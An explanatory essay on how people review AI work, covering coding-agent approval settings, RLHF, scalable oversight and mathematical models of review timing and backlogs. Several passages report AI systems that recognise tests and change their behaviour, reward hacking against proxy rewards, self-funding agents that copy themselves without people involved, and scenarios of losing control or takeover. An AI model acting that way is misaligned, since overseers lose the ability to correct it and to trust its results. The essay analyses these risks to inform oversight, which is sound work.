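# Human feedback and checking of AI work: effects on usefulness and safety, and what happens when output outpaces review

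## What the human feedback loop is

A human feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces something, a person examines it, and the person's response changes what the system does next. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a letter, finds it too stiff, and asks for a friendlier one. Companies also use feedback loops in training, when paid raters pick the better of two answers and their choices help train the next model. People rely on these loops to make AI useful, because most people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to specify a good one in advance. They also rely on them for safety, because a person checking the work can stop a system that has started doing something nobody wanted.

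Checking is the part of the feedback loop in which a person examines an output or an action and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. An escaped defect is an error that gets past this check and reaches whoever uses the work.

### One task, start to finish

Programming is a good example because programmers checked each other's work long before AI. A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching files, editing them and running commands, with or without a person approving each step. *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code, describes how the agent handles a request for a like button. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result for the person to check.

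Suppose she clicks the button and the count goes from 0 to 1, but when she reloads the page it is 0 again. She tells the agent, which finds that the count was never saved to the database, changes the code and returns it to her. If she works in a team, the change then becomes a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague reviews before merging it.

A lot happened before she saw anything, though. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the agent might do when a user asks it to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to choose its next step, and it can chain dozens of actions together. The user doesn't have to take part, but she can press Escape to stop the agent at once, or type a correction while it works, which it reads before its next step. She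 can also rewind its edits, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. Rewinding restores only files, so it can't undo changes to a live database or a deployment of the page.

A setting controls how often the agent stops to ask for approval. In manual mode, it shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow a file edit or shell command before it happens. In plan mode, it proposes a plan without changing the source files. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking anyone. In recent versions, new terminal sessions start in auto mode.

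### Tight loops and loose ones

Loops like this one vary in how long the person takes to respond, how much of the work they see, how closely they look, and whether they can stop or undo what they find. Feedback distance is how much an AI system does, and how much time passes, before a person's judgement can correct it. Time alone is a poor measure, because an agent that waits overnight for an answer has done no harm in the meantime, while one that keeps working may have built forty further changes on top of its mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes some feedback distance in its definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight is much less frequent than the system's actions.

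How much of the work a reviewer sees and how closely they examine it can easily vary separately. For example, one reviewer might skim all twenty changed files while another runs a single file with awkward inputs. Which of them finds the error depends on where it is, which neither knows beforehand.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat's. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention did. A failure at any step makes the rest useless. For monitoring to work, the right information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to work, the overseer needs the skill and authority to act, and some action has to be feasible at that moment.

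The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields in which the human had different roles: preventing accidents in aviation, authorising strikes in the debate over autonomous weapons, and providing training data in machine learning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, which gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. A person *on* the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, which takes less effort but relies on vigilance that fades. A person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which works for large volumes but finds harm to individuals late.

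In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, is brought in too late, lacks the resources to check the work, or has no authority to stop it. Feedback given through a like button can have all of these problems.

Human review can fail because the reviewer sees too little of the work or sees it too late. For example, a developer might approve a plan to "store likes in the database". The plan is fine, but the code lets one visitor like the page a thousand times. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. Reading every line carefully is also too late if the developer does it the morning after the agent altered the live database.

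Suppose an AI's change touches forty files and the tests barely cover them. To check it, the reviewer would have to work out what the whole change should do, but she can accept it with one click. Jarmak argues that when checking takes so much more effort than accepting, shallow review is the rational response, even for someone who intends to be careful. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough scrutiny, also makes shallow review more likely.

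Lack of authority is the hardest to spot from outside, because the person may be doing everything right. Jarmak encountered it in an approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for a human. When components were missing, scripts skipped the step where they should have waited.

### The loop in use and the loop in training

The developer's complaint about the like button changed one piece of code. It did not change the model behind the agent, which may well make the same mistake for the next customer. She can write a standing instruction that the agent loads in every later session, but that helps only the people who share her project. When people's ratings are used in training, they change the model itself and so affect every later user, but only after a long delay. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in hospitals between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting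 one AI-generated report, and what they call systemic oversight, such as a designer noticing that a model is drifting over many cases and retraining it.

The person's job also differs between training and use after release. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much research on supervising stronger models aims to produce training signals, whereas after release the overseer is often someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A method that yields good ratings on average over thousands of examples may be of little use to someone who has ten minutes to judge a single answer.

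Companies can also connect the two loops by training on what users accept and reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired user accepts any explanation that reads smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour smooth explanations, which further weaken the next user's scrutiny. The researchers raise this as a concern but do not measure it.

### How ratings change a model

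The standard method for using ratings to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

The human feedback loop starts with a model that has learned to do little except continue text. When Lambert gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it adds George W. Bush and then continues with plant-breeding treaties and facts about the calendar. So developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers. Next they show people alternative answers to the same prompt and record which ones they prefer. They use those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts human ratings and gives any answer a single score. The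 language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual reward model rests on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an option with a 2-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

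Developers need the reward model because it can score far more answers than people could ever read. It is also the weak point of the loop, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". If the language model is optimised too hard against that signal, it learns to give answers that score well without being better, for instance longer ones. Developers limit this by penalising the model for becoming too different from the version they started with.

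RLHF is now one of several training stages. A newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers automatically where possible, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. People choose the problems and write the tests but don't rate individual answers. If a test is wrong, the model learns to satisfy it anyway.

### What scalable oversight sets out to do

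RLHF assumes that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight methods are meant to work without that assumption by letting people or weaker models reliably judge the work of systems more capable than they are.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give two standard definitions of scalable oversight, which address different problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) wanted to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The first problem can arise even when a reviewer could understand every line but lacks the time to do so. Bodkin and colleagues think this problem comes first, with the volume of AI work overwhelming reviewers long before the work exceeds what experts can understand.

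Bodkin and colleagues' *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) briefly surveys the methods. Some break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, then recombine the results. Process supervision rates each step of the reasoning, and in mathematics it has outperformed rating only the final outcome. Constitutional AI replaces part of the human rating with feedback from a model that follows written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge. The paper reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of frontier labs using such protocols in production. That is fair for debate but less so for AI feedback, which developers now use routinely in training.

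### More output, the same readers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the evaluator METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. By August 2026, according to a figure cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected course and approved. One person can start many such agents at once, but people disagree about how far to let them run unattended.

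*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 14,000 words an hour. That rate is for reading prose without having to look for mistakes. Reading has not sped up, but the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Quantity still matters for reviewers because it determines how much they have to read. A team that spent an hour a day reading its members' changes in 2024 would need eight hours at the same pace. Tests and AI reviewers can do some of this work, but people then have to rely on them to find mistakes.

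### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorems about scalable oversight generally assume that the AI is answering a well-defined computational question of bounded difficulty, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from its ability to learn facts about the world that people haven't learned. If so, the theorems are still true but cover less of what people need to supervise.

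Experiments can establish causes. If researchers randomly assign people to check work with or without an aid, and those with the aid catch more planted errors, then the aid made the difference for those people and those errors. That doesn't establish that it would help in a busy office. Jarmak also warns that nearly all the experimental evidence on oversight that the book draws on predates agents that work for long stretches. Accepting one suggested function is a different task from reviewing the result of a long run, and researchers have rarely tested whether findings about the first apply to the second.

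Usage records, such as logs of which actions people approved, cover a lot of real work but are easy to misread. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would repeat a material error every time if left alone. Similarly, a rising approval rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have got tired, and distinguishing the two requires some measure of later failures.

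Surveys are good evidence of what people believe and how their work feels to them, but they measure amounts less reliably. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, but the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Laws and company policies need similar care. Syed and colleagues cite legislation and standards to show what these require, never as evidence that they work.

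A case report can show that something is possible, and often how it happened. One of Jarmak's systems had a control that should have blocked code changes until there was a reproducible failure to fix, but a required program was missing and the control silently let every change through. This one case is enough to show that installing a safeguard doesn't guarantee protection. As Jarmak says, it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Collecting more cases doesn't either, because people write up the failures they notice and seldom write up ordinary days.

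## Arguments for and against keeping people in the loop

People worried about feedback distance long before the term existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued, against common belief, that people cannot always step in and redirect a machine they have built. He granted that they may eventually understand anything a machine does, but because machines work faster than people, that understanding may come long after the machine has finished. Similarly, a driver may see a wall and brake too late to avoid hitting it.

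Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It reviewed records of earlier games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could clearly beat its designer, who had chosen the features but no longer had a working understanding of how it reached its moves. Anyone could still have switched it off between moves, so the example supports Wiener's worry that people can lose track of how a machine decides, but not his worry that they can lose the ability to stop it.

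Wiener argued that a stop button is useless to someone who doesn't know it is time to press it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which people may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people can't interrupt a machine in time, he concluded, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

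### Three reasons for a short feedback distance

The case for frequent human feedback rests on the premises that feedback carries information about what people want that no instruction contains, that uncorrected errors compound, and that capable systems can make irreversible errors.

Instructions are incomplete because people often don't know what matters to them until they see it missing. Someone who asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon may get one that requires a night on an airport floor. They could have ruled that out in advance, but they could never list everything else they would object to. Better models are better at inferring preferences that most people share, but they still need the user's input on preferences that are peculiar to that user.

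Some goals are easier to state in full. An agent trying to prove a theorem doesn't need anyone to explain partway through what a proof is, which helps explain why AI has done so well in mathematics with little human guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But a precise goal can be the wrong one. Wiener considered a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may earn a winning score in a way that destroys the country. The first premise is therefore strongest for open-ended work and for deciding which precise goal to set.

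The premise that errors build on one another also needs qualifying, because the errors that build up are mostly those that cause no visible failure. Suppose an agent analysing a survey records every unanswered question as a zero. The averages come out low but plausible, and the agent writes twenty tables and a policy recommendation based on them. Someone who looks at the data early on can fix this with one line of code, but someone who sees only the recommendation may never find the error. If the agent had instead misspelled a column name, the program would have crashed and the agent would have corrected the mistake. People are therefore most useful where they can notice problems that the agent's own tests don't detect.

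In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advised programmers to keep the AI on a short leash. He said that receiving 10,000 lines of new code instantly didn't help him much because he still had to check them for bugs. He preferred small, specific changes, shown in an interface that makes them quick to accept or reject. He also wanted products to let users choose how much autonomy to give the AI for each task. This was one very experienced programmer's advice about the models of mid-2025, and he offered no experiment to support it.

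The best reason to involve a person before an agent acts is that some errors can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email or make a stranger forget a leaked password. Most actions aren't like this, so the argument is stronger for having the agent stop before a few dangerous actions than for having a person read everything. But it is hard to tell which actions are dangerous. A small change to a permission setting may expose every customer's records, while deleting a folder may be harmless if there is a backup.

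### Agents that pay their own way

All three premises came up in a public argument in February 2026. In a post that Bankless reproduces, the developer Sigil Wen announced what he called "the first AI that earns its existence" and said it could improve and copy itself with no person involved. His open-source project, the Automaton, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet to pay for its own computing and lets it rewrite its code and start copies of itself.

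Wen argues that AI systems can already think well enough to do valuable work but can't act on it without a person to open the accounts and pay the bills. He therefore wanted to give them what he called write access to the world. His agents would still face some discipline because they must sell something to survive. COAI Research's *Position* quotes the project's rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The project also has written rules against harm and deception, which copies inherit, and keeps a log of the agent's changes to itself for its creator to audit. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview, Wen expects agents to outnumber people eventually as they become cheaper to run. He also expects most of their ventures to fail and a few to do very well, as with startups.

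Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the start of his post, in which he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". He argued that a long feedback distance produces slop for now instead of solving people's problems, and that it raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Buterin thought the task of this era was to choose the direction of AI progress and not to speed it up further.

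Wen has an answer to the charge of slop, because payment is a form of feedback. If a customer pays an agent for a logo and comes back for another, the agent learns something about what that customer wants. But payment gives information only about the people who pay. An agent that sends a million spam emails may earn enough to keep running from the forty people who reply, and the others have no way to charge it for their time. Selection makes this worse, because if an agent that misleads customers earns more than an honest one, it can afford more copies of itself. The written rules will prevent this only if someone is reading the logs.

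Neither man offered much data. Buterin didn't measure how much slop such agents produce, and Wen was vague about which of the agents' businesses made money. TBPN Digest reports that Wen was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. He still seems to have been covering much of the agents' costs himself.

EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes a further objection, that supposedly sovereign agents usually depend on models run by a few central companies. This weakens the claim that the agents are independent, but it also means that those companies could still cut them off. The companies may not know when to do so, which is the problem Wiener raised. A company that serves millions of requests sees an agent's individual queries to the model, but may not know what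 business the agent is running.

### Losing control slowly or quickly

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that societies could remove people from the loop without anyone intending to. They reason that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will lose the leverage that came from being needed. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is the case in some oil-rich states today.

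On this argument, the damage could happen even if no AI system rebelled or made a mistake. A bank might replace its loan officers with a system that makes better decisions, and every decision could pass a careful check. The damage would come from the combined effect of many such replacements, which nobody is in a position to approve or reject. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that got rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.

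Kulveit and colleagues support this with historical comparisons, but these can't be used to estimate how likely the process is or how long it would take. People could also respond while they still have influence, for instance by taxing automation or reserving some decisions for elected officials. Checking individual outputs more carefully wouldn't help much, because the relevant feedback loop is political and takes years.

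Paul Christiano fears a much faster loss of control. He helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but gave his views in November 2026 as a private citizen. His main short-term concern is handing AI research itself over to AI. He described this research as "increasingly automated" in an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand over as much of this work as possible. People would eventually only read experimental results and review reports written by AI systems.

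Christiano argues that automation greatly increases the amount and quality of work going into AI research, so the systems improve faster and then speed up the research again. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said it was quite likely that developers would lose control of their systems at some point in a rapid process of this kind. He also doubted that their methods of assessing risk were mature enough for them to notice when things started to go wrong. Tests may not reveal the problem either, because AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, as he told an audience in Toronto.

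Even developers who noticed the danger might be unwilling to pause, because a foreign government that had stolen their methods could carry on without them. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. He told Patel that improving security would take months, possibly as long as a year. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough".

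Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, in his first Toronto lecture, Christiano called the risk over three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. These numbers are one expert's judgement and aren't based on any record of past cases. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted few people share his view that companies should pause now.

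The alternative is to let AI systems help solve the problem. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution along the way. People would then have to judge a safety method they couldn't have invented, proposed by the kind of system it is supposed to control. Scalable oversight would have to work before they could trust the answer.

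### People are poor monitors

Still, adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system safer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

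People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

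Taking over from a computer is difficult because skills fade without practice. An operator who ran a plant by hand for ten years and then watched a computer run it for five may be out of practice when the computer fails. He is also likely to face an unusual situation, since the computer handles the ordinary ones. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by manual control, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen in programming. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he was starting to lose his ability to write code by hand, only weeks after he had begun leaving most of it to agents.

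A person reviewing an AI agent's work can often spend an afternoon on a decision that a plant operator would have to make in seconds, and she can ask for more tests. But many approval prompts put her in a position similar to the operator's, with a long series of harmless requests and an occasional dangerous one. Experiments have found that people often miss the dangerous one.

Bainbridge proposed changing the operator's job rather than removing the operator. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. For a software team, this might mean that programmers still write some features themselves. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending would reduce what a company saves on staff by buying the system.

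### Oversight as a legal requirement

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more political objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and argued that the policies make matters worse by giving flawed systems an appearance of legitimacy.

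Suppose a welfare office buys a system that often flags honest claimants as frauds. When critics object, the office answers that a caseworker makes every final decision. The caseworker has three minutes for each file and cannot find out why the system flagged it, so she usually agrees with it. When an innocent family loses its income, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the office can blame the caseworker. The office would also have found it harder to defend buying the system without her.

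Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law that relies on human oversight, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

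The article is better than a bare requirement to have a human in the loop, because it lists what the person must be able to do. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an overseer who can reverse a decision may not notice that it is wrong, and knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. He therefore opposes using human oversight as an excuse, but his argument allows for oversight that has been tested.

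### Better models and faster rivals

Many people in AI expect models to need less supervision as they improve. This is reasonable for any fixed task. For example, a programmer who reviewed every line of a 2024 model's code may sensibly skim the same kind of code from a 2026 model. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that the share of his code written by agents had risen from about 20% to about 80% between November and December 2025. He still advised watching agents closely on any code that matters, because their mistakes had changed from simple slips to subtle conceptual errors.

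However, the tasks don't stay fixed. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one task out of ten, and a team gives it 100 tasks a month. A better model makes a serious error in one task out of a hundred, so the team gives it 5,000 a month. Monthly serious errors rise from 10 to 50, and each is probably harder to find. The team may still be better off, depending on how much harm an undetected error does. But it can only know that the error rate has fallen if somebody has been checking. A team that stops checking because the model is good will have no recent evidence of its reliability when it gives the model a new kind of work.

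Competition puts pressure even on those who accept all this. If one company reviews every change and its rival reviews none, the rival may release its product first and take the customers. Gibbs reports that Christiano sees the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" as a central problem and fears a race to the bottom among AI developers. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who argues that handing more to machines has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a lab employee who expected AI to rule over people permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop this one.

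A company has a selfish reason to check its work when errors hurt its own customers, but much less reason when the harm falls on everyone else. The usual remedy in that case is a rule that binds all competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whose views Mowshowitz summarises, wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. Mowshowitz notes that this plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

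Being slower may also matter less than it seems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. If a hospital needs two years to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures around a diagnostic tool, an extra month spent checking the tool makes little difference. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, where human judgement is hardest to replace.

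This reply is weakest inside AI companies. Their engineers adopt new models immediately, without needing approval from a body such as a hospital board, so review can easily become the slowest step in their work. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If Christiano is right about how fast that research could move, skipping review would be most dangerous at these companies, which also have the most to gain from skipping it.

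## Mathematical models of how much checking pays

A company that skips review saves time now but may have to deal with uncaught errors later. Simple mathematical models can be used to weigh the time saved against the harm from those errors, given values for quantities such as how often an AI system errs and how well people check its work. These values have to be estimated separately, but the models can show which of them affect the result most.

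### How often to check

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes mistakes at random, at an average rate of p per minute. A person checks its work every k minutes, and each check takes c minutes. The check always finds a mistake if there is one, and the agent then has to redo everything it did after the mistake.

Checking takes c/k minutes for each minute of work. A mistake is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average it spoils half an interval, or k/2 minutes. Redoing spoiled work therefore takes about pk/2 minutes for each minute of work, as long as mistakes are rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval. The total overhead is

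c/k + pk/2.

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at k = √(2c/p). If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent errs once every 100 minutes (p = 1/100), the best interval is about 32 minutes. Doubling or halving the interval raises the overhead by only a quarter, so the exact timing doesn't matter much.

If errors become four times rarer, the best interval only doubles, to about 63 minutes, because each remaining error spoils more work when checks are further apart.

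This result doesn't hold for irreversible errors, because the formula includes only the time spent redoing work. Suppose that once in 10,000 minutes the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, and the damage equals 50,000 minutes of work. This adds an average loss of 5 minutes per minute of work, whatever the value of k. The formula would still give a checking interval of 32 minutes, even if the damage were a hundred times worse. Checking more often afterwards can't retrieve the file, so someone has to approve the email before the agent sends it.

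*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways in which agents' errors build on one another, which make long intervals riskier than the formula suggests.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a more realistic model in *When Should Users Check?*, giving each step of a task its own chance of success. They first watched eight people use agents. After finding a bad result, people usually searched through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimise the expected time. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the first step is right, the algorithm schedules checks after steps two and three, and then at the end.

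The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents with planted errors. Participants finished 13.54% faster with the algorithm's checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the algorithm's checks. The study didn't test evenly spaced checks, so it is better evidence for checking partway through than for the algorithm's timing. The model also requires a clear distinction between correct and incorrect actions. In the earlier study, an agent sometimes booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and people couldn't easily say whether that was a mistake.

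Checks may also take longer as a piece of work grows, because the reviewer has more to read. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that the gaps between checks should then never get shorter, so the person should check often at first and less often later. If every check takes the same time, the gaps should be nearly equal. They assume that the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants grows the longer it works alone.

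The test used ten web pages, each built in ten sections. Pages checked after sections 1, 3 and 6 averaged 7.74 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.56 for checks after sections 2, 5 and 8, and 6.58 for checks after sections 7, 8 and 9. Unchecked pages averaged 4.36. The difference between the top two schedules is small enough to be chance, but the reviewer has less to read with the earlier one. Language models played the builder, the human overseer and the judge, so the test is weak evidence about real reviewers.

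A schedule fixed in advance also doesn't change in response to what the checks reveal. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it continue. The paper therefore treats how much to check and when to hand over control as one problem.

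### When reviews form a queue

These models assume that a reviewer is free whenever the agent needs a check. For a second illustration, suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day on average, and that λ changes arrive each day at random times. If review times also vary at random, queueing theory gives the mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review as

1/(10 − λ) days.

At 8 arrivals a day, the delay is half a day. At 9.5 it is 2 days, so 19% more work makes the delay four times as long. The reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy morning, and she can't use an idle hour to review changes that haven't arrived yet.

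At 12 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit, by about two changes a day. After 20 working days, about 40 changes are waiting, and an agent can build further work on each one before it is reviewed. Real teams won't follow this curve exactly because review delays also depend on priorities and holidays.

A more accurate AI system doesn't necessarily leave people with less work to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

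In practice, a team with a growing backlog will probably accept fewer changes, hire another reviewer or, most easily, spend less time on each change. If the reviewer halves her time per change, she can handle 20 a day, and with 12 arriving each day the mean delay falls to an eighth of a day. This clears the backlog, but more defects may get through.

### How long to look at each draft

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should spend checking a draft. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

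In this model, a draft contains one serious defect with probability q. A worker who searches steadily takes κ minutes on average to find a defect that is there, so the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5, the worker finds about 63% of defects within 5 minutes and 86% within 10. A defect that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. A defect that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on. (The letter c now stands for the cost of an escaped defect, not the time for a check.) The expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped defects is

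V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ).

The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, which means that q must exceed the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R).

The benefit of another minute shrinks as the search goes on, because the worker has probably already found any defect there was. After V minutes, another minute saves q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes on average. The worker should stop when this falls to 1, which happens at

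V = κ ln(q/q†).

Lijo uses the example of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of a model's drafts have a defect, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes. If a better model leaves defects in 2% of drafts, about 4 minutes is enough.

The share of drafts with an escaped defect is q × e^(−V/κ), which equals q†, or 0.85%, for both models. The better model saves the worker 8 minutes a draft but doesn't reduce this share, because a sensible worker responds to fewer errors by checking less. The worker stops checking only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. Any further improvement then means fewer defects for the people who use the work.

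Work ends up with fewer defects when they are easier to find. If every figure in a draft came with a link to its source, κ might fall from 5 minutes to 2.5. That would halve both the threshold and the share of defects that escape.

In the model, too much trust in AI can look efficient. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%. She checks for less than a minute instead of 12 and makes fewer repairs, so she appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but ten times as many defects escape. The extra defects add about 46 minutes a draft later, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. If someone else has to deal with them, her timesheet will include only the saving. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes a draft. Overestimating it tenfold would waste only about 7 minutes a draft on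 unnecessary checking.

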